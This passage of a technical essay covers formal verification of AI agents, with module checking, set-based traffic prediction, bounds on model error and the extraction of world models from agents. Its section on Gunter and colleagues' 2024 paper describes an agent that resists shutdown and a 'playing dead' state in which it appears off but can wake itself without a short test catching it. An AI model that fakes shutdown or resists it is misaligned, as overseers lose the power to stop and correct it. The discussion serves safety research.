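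Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough without facts about initial conditions, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote. Those facts can be hard to collect. A Google team spent years mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. Defenders of the approach propose starting from a set of possible states, but a large set can make a proof fail, as it did for JuliaReach's quadrotor. Missing data then makes the analysis imprecise instead of wrong, which is an improvement but may still leave the developer without a proof.

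Other people are the hardest part of an open environment to model. Someone might post a chatbot's answer online, quote it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so a modeller can't know in advance whose mind to include. Defenders largely concede this and don't recommend their approach for chatbots, or for any problem that depends on what particular individuals do. They suggest using it for power grids, supply chains and critical software instead. This frustrates some critics who otherwise like formal methods, because defenders call the work urgent on account of very capable general AI but argue that it is feasible in closed, well-understood domains.

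For an agent that writes to people, this objection rules out a complete model but still allows a partial one that ignores psychology and covers only how each message can change the server's permissions.

AI agents proved thousands of lemmas in 2026, although the sceptics had also expected AI to be of little help before superintelligence. People still had to check that the definitions described the right thing.

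### Checking against every possible neighbour

*Module checking*, which Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi proposed in 1996, is one strict way to include people in a model without predicting what they will do. It starts from the tree of all possible runs. Wherever the environment has a choice, it may rule out any of its options as long as at least one remains, and the required property must hold in every tree that can result.

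Suppose the file agent works under the tool contracts, so it can delete either copy but never the last one. Only the administrator can recreate a missing backup, and it must always be possible to get a missing backup back. An ordinary model checker reports success because it finds a run in which the administrator recreates the backup, but a module checker reports failure because it also checks the case where the administrator never does.

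The two methods give the same result for "no run loses both copies", because the unpruned tree contains everything any administrator might do. Module checking therefore matters mainly for requirements about recovery. It can take time exponential in the length of the requirement.

In alternating-time logic, the guarantee a developer wants is:

⟨⟨gatekeeper⟩⟩ G safe

Here G means "always", so the formula means that the gatekeeper can keep the system safe at all times, whatever everyone else does. Zhong and Zhu answer this kind of question for their harness by calculation.

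The standard version of the logic assumes that everyone sees the whole state. Suppose the administrator has to choose which copy to recreate without seeing which is missing. If the administrator plans to recreate the backup first, the agent can delete the live data, wait while the administrator wastes a turn, and then delete the backup. Every fixed plan fails against some order of deletions, so the administrator can no longer guarantee that a copy survives. For teams whose members see different things and remember the past, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the team can guarantee an outcome.

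Treating everyone else as hostile is sound, but often useless for choosing between agents. A hostile administrator with full rights can delete both copies while the agent does nothing, so harm counts as reachable even for an agent with no tools. A developer can get a more useful answer by assuming that other people follow certain rules, an idea that researchers on automated driving have taken furthest.

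### Where the other cars could be

Koschi and Althoff (2020) point out in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* that absolute safety is impossible on a road, because anyone can drive into the back of an automated car. They aim instead for *legal safety*, which Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) define in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

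The car therefore needs to know everywhere that another vehicle could legally be over the next few seconds. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, calculate this as follows:

1. Ignore the road. If tyre grip limits acceleration in any direction to a, then after t seconds the vehicle is inside a circle of radius ½at². The centre is where it would be if it had kept its speed and direction.
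2. Ignore the limits on cornering. Work out how far the vehicle could get along its lane at full acceleration, given its engine power and a maximum speed, if it cut every corner.
3. Discard everything off the road.
4. Keep only the area that all three steps allow.

Each step gives an area that certainly contains the vehicle, so the overlap does too. For a vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second, with a = 10 metres per second squared, the circles grow quickly:

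| Time | Distance to the centre | Radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 25 m | 5 m |
| 2 s | 50 m | 20 m |
| 3 s | 75 m | 45 m |

After three seconds the circle is 90 metres across, so the lane and road limits have to do much of the narrowing. The program covers whole intervals of time because checking only separate moments could miss a collision between them.

Koschi and Althoff use eleven assumptions, including these:

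| Assumption | Basis | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited acceleration and braking | Physics | 8 m/s² for vehicles, 3.5 for cyclists, 1 for pedestrians |
| Obeying the speed limit | Law | Up to 20% over |
| No reversing | Law | On |
| No driving in oncoming lanes | Law | On |
| Giving way | Law | On, if the map includes priorities |
| Keeping a safe distance from the automated car | Law | Allows it a one-second reaction time |

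The last rule stops the program from predicting that a passing vehicle will swerve directly in front of the automated car. Because this rule removes space from the prediction, the program has to underestimate the safe distance.

To account for road users outside the car's view, the program adds a "phantom" wherever a lane or path crosses the edge of that view. Each phantom might be travelling at any permitted speed. At one simulated junction, with a view of 33 metres, the program added three vehicles, two cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. The car then avoids all the predicted areas as a predictive safety filter would, with every plan ending in a stop.

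### What the road tests found

Althoff and Magdici compared their predictions with recordings of 1,074 vehicles on a Los Angeles highway. None left its predicted area within the two-second horizon. If the vehicles were independent, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but this bound applies only to that road on one morning in 2005.

Koschi and Althoff tested their version in a car park in 2018, where an automated BMW stopped for a pedestrian and moved off once the way was clear. In March 2019 they ran the predictions during four drives on public roads around Munich. In 29,818 planning steps, the program made 163,715 predictions for detected road users and 211,863 for phantoms. The researchers calculated the car's plans afterwards, because the authorities hadn't approved automated driving, so this test didn't show how traffic would respond to the plans. They found a safe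 plan in all but a few situations. In one of the exceptions, the program lacked the information that the automated car had right of way.

The assumptions failed at very different rates:

| Assumption broken | Motor vehicles | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceleration limit | 0.03% | 0.59% | 6.91% |
| Maximum speed | 0% | 0.27% | 5.83% |
| Speed limit plus 20% | 0.21% | – | – |
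| No reversing | 2.01% | 0.27% | – |
| Staying on the permitted road or lane | 2.27% | 31.07% | – |

Koschi and Althoff say these violations occurred "a few times", which is fair for motor vehicles but hardly for cyclists. Most of the violations came from measurement errors or gaps in the map, such as a missing cycling route, rather than from bad behaviour.

When a road user breaks an assumption, the program raises the limit for them or drops the rule, as does CommonRoad's prediction tool *SPOT*. The predicted area then grows, which leaves the automated car less room. Althoff and Magdici note that dropping a rule therefore makes the car more cautious.

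The correction only helps the next plan, though. In 1.6 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 2 metres per second covers 3.2 metres, while one running at 6 metres per second covers 9.6. If the car has planned for a walking pedestrian, it may be unable to avoid one who runs. Koschi and Althoff accept that some collisions will then be inevitable and suggest switching to a mode that reduces the damage.

Pek and colleagues simulated the full system and found that it prevented accidents without making the car drive worse, according to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the method to a language model that makes driving decisions. It checks compliance with traffic rules using the most likely movements of other vehicles, but uses the full predicted sets to rule out collisions. The guarantee still covers only behaviour that fits the assumed rules.

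A developer could write similar rules for the people around a software agent, such as "administrators never delete the last copy", and stop assuming a rule holds for anyone who breaks it. But software has no physical limit like tyre grip to restrict how much can change in a short time. One message can reach thousands of people in a second, and one call can delete a database. Stopping is also usually an option for a car, but stopping an agent doesn't take back an email it has already sent.

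### Wrong probabilities and missing transitions

A model can include every possible event and still get the probabilities wrong. Let d be the largest difference between the probability that the model gives to any set of next states and the true probability, for any state and action. Let e(i) be the largest error in the risk of harm within i steps. Then:

e(0) = 0

e(i) ≤ e(i − 1) + d

e(k) ≤ kd

At each step, the model puts at most a share d of the probability on the wrong states. The predicted risk in those states can be wrong by at most 1, so each step adds at most d to the total error. With d = 0.001, the predicted risk over 100 steps is off by at most 0.1.

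Suppose each deletion on the file server has a 90% chance of working in the model, when the true figure is 95%. The true worst-case risk over two steps is then 0.9025, but the risk calculated from the model is 0.81. The error of 0.0925 is within the limit of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.

The limit is less useful for rare disasters. The careless agent described earlier had an estimated two-step risk of 0.0004. If d = 0.001, the true risk could be as high as 0.0024, six times the estimate. To keep the error below one in a million over 100 steps, d would have to be below 10⁻⁸. It would take about 300 million clean trials to rule out even one unwanted transition with a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more.

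A missing transition can cause a much larger error in the proven risk. Suppose the model leaves out an action that closes the customer's account and erases both copies. The worst-case risk computed from the model is 0 for any number of steps, but the true worst-case risk is 1 after a single step. For that action d = 1, so the kd limit is at least 1 and rules nothing out. A model based on Railway's dashboard would have had this fault.

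Omitting a transition from the model can matter much more if the agent controls that transition. If the model omits a disk failure that happens by itself with probability one in a million per step, a proof that data loss is impossible is false, but the additional risk over 100 steps is at most one in 10,000. If the agent can choose the omitted transition, the worst-case risk can jump from 0 to 1. Including a transition that doesn't exist can only cause a false alarm, so a modeller who isn't sure whether a transition exists should include it.

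### When an agent still shuts down in a changed world

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one world will also accept it in a slightly different one. The paper treats shutdown as a set of states the agent can't leave. A world counts as safe if every nearly optimal policy reaches one of those states within N steps on average.

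To compare worlds, they measure the distance between states:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over actions of [c₁ · (difference in reward) + c₂ · (distance between the next states)]

The weights c₁ and c₂ add up to 1. Two states are close if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close.

Gunter and colleagues prove that an agent remains safe after a small enough change to its environment, provided no other state is too close to shutdown. If every policy within ε of optimal shuts down within N steps in the original environment, then every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so within N + 1 steps in the changed one.

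Without that condition, an arbitrarily small change can destroy the guarantee. In their example, the new world has a "playing dead" state, in which the agent appears to be off but can wake itself with a small probability at each step. If that probability is 0.001, the agent stays there for 1,000 steps on average. Every route that used to end in shutdown now leads to this state, so nearly optimal agents never shut down. The change removed the real shutdown, so the agent didn't choose the fake one over it. A tester who watched for a few hundred steps would probably not see it wake.

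The positive result is also limited, because the permitted change may be extremely small and an agent can resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe. Adding a 1/N chance of shutdown to every step would make any world safe by this definition.

Gunter and colleagues also study fixed policies such as language models. For these policies, the state includes the model's internal numerical representation of its input. A small change to the input changes the output probabilities only slightly, which limits how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall. The theorem could cover a reworded request, but an attacker's instructions might change the input far more than it allows.

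### Recovering a model from the agent

If people can't write a good enough model, they might be able to extract one from the agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this is possible for any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps. The method needs only the agent's choices, not access to its internal workings.

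The method gives the agent either-or goals. For example, someone could ask the agent to commit, before ten attempted deletions, to either "at most r will work" or "more than r will work". If each deletion works 90% of the time, a perfect agent chooses "more than r" up to r = 8 and "at most r" from r = 9. The value of r at which the agent switches indicates the approximate success rate.

Let P be the true probability of a transition and n the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most:

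√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.07. It falls as the agent becomes more capable, so the most capable agents would provide the best models. In tests on random worlds with 20 states, the average error fell at about the predicted rate, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

The theorem is also a partial answer to the sceptics, because it implies that no agent can be reliably good at long and varied tasks in an environment too unpredictable for anyone to learn a model of.

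But an agent can be very capable without modelling the rare events that matter for safety. For a transition with probability P = 0.001, with the same n and δ, the error can be nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability, so the recovered model could leave the transition out. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that optimize only for the next step.

A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes every state can be reached from every other. This assumption fails on the file server once the agent sends a notice or destroys the last copy of a file, because neither action can be undone. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the whole state and that the rules never change, neither of which holds in an open environment.

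Zou (2026) raises a related concern in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. The world models that AI systems learn today can be good at predicting what is likely, but they usually don't represent the limits within which their predictions hold. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility but be unable to show how much less safe a particular car becomes when its sensors deteriorate. A developer who extracted a model from the file agent would likewise have to add the permanent deletions by hand, from the cloud provider's documentation and from accidents such as PocketOS's.
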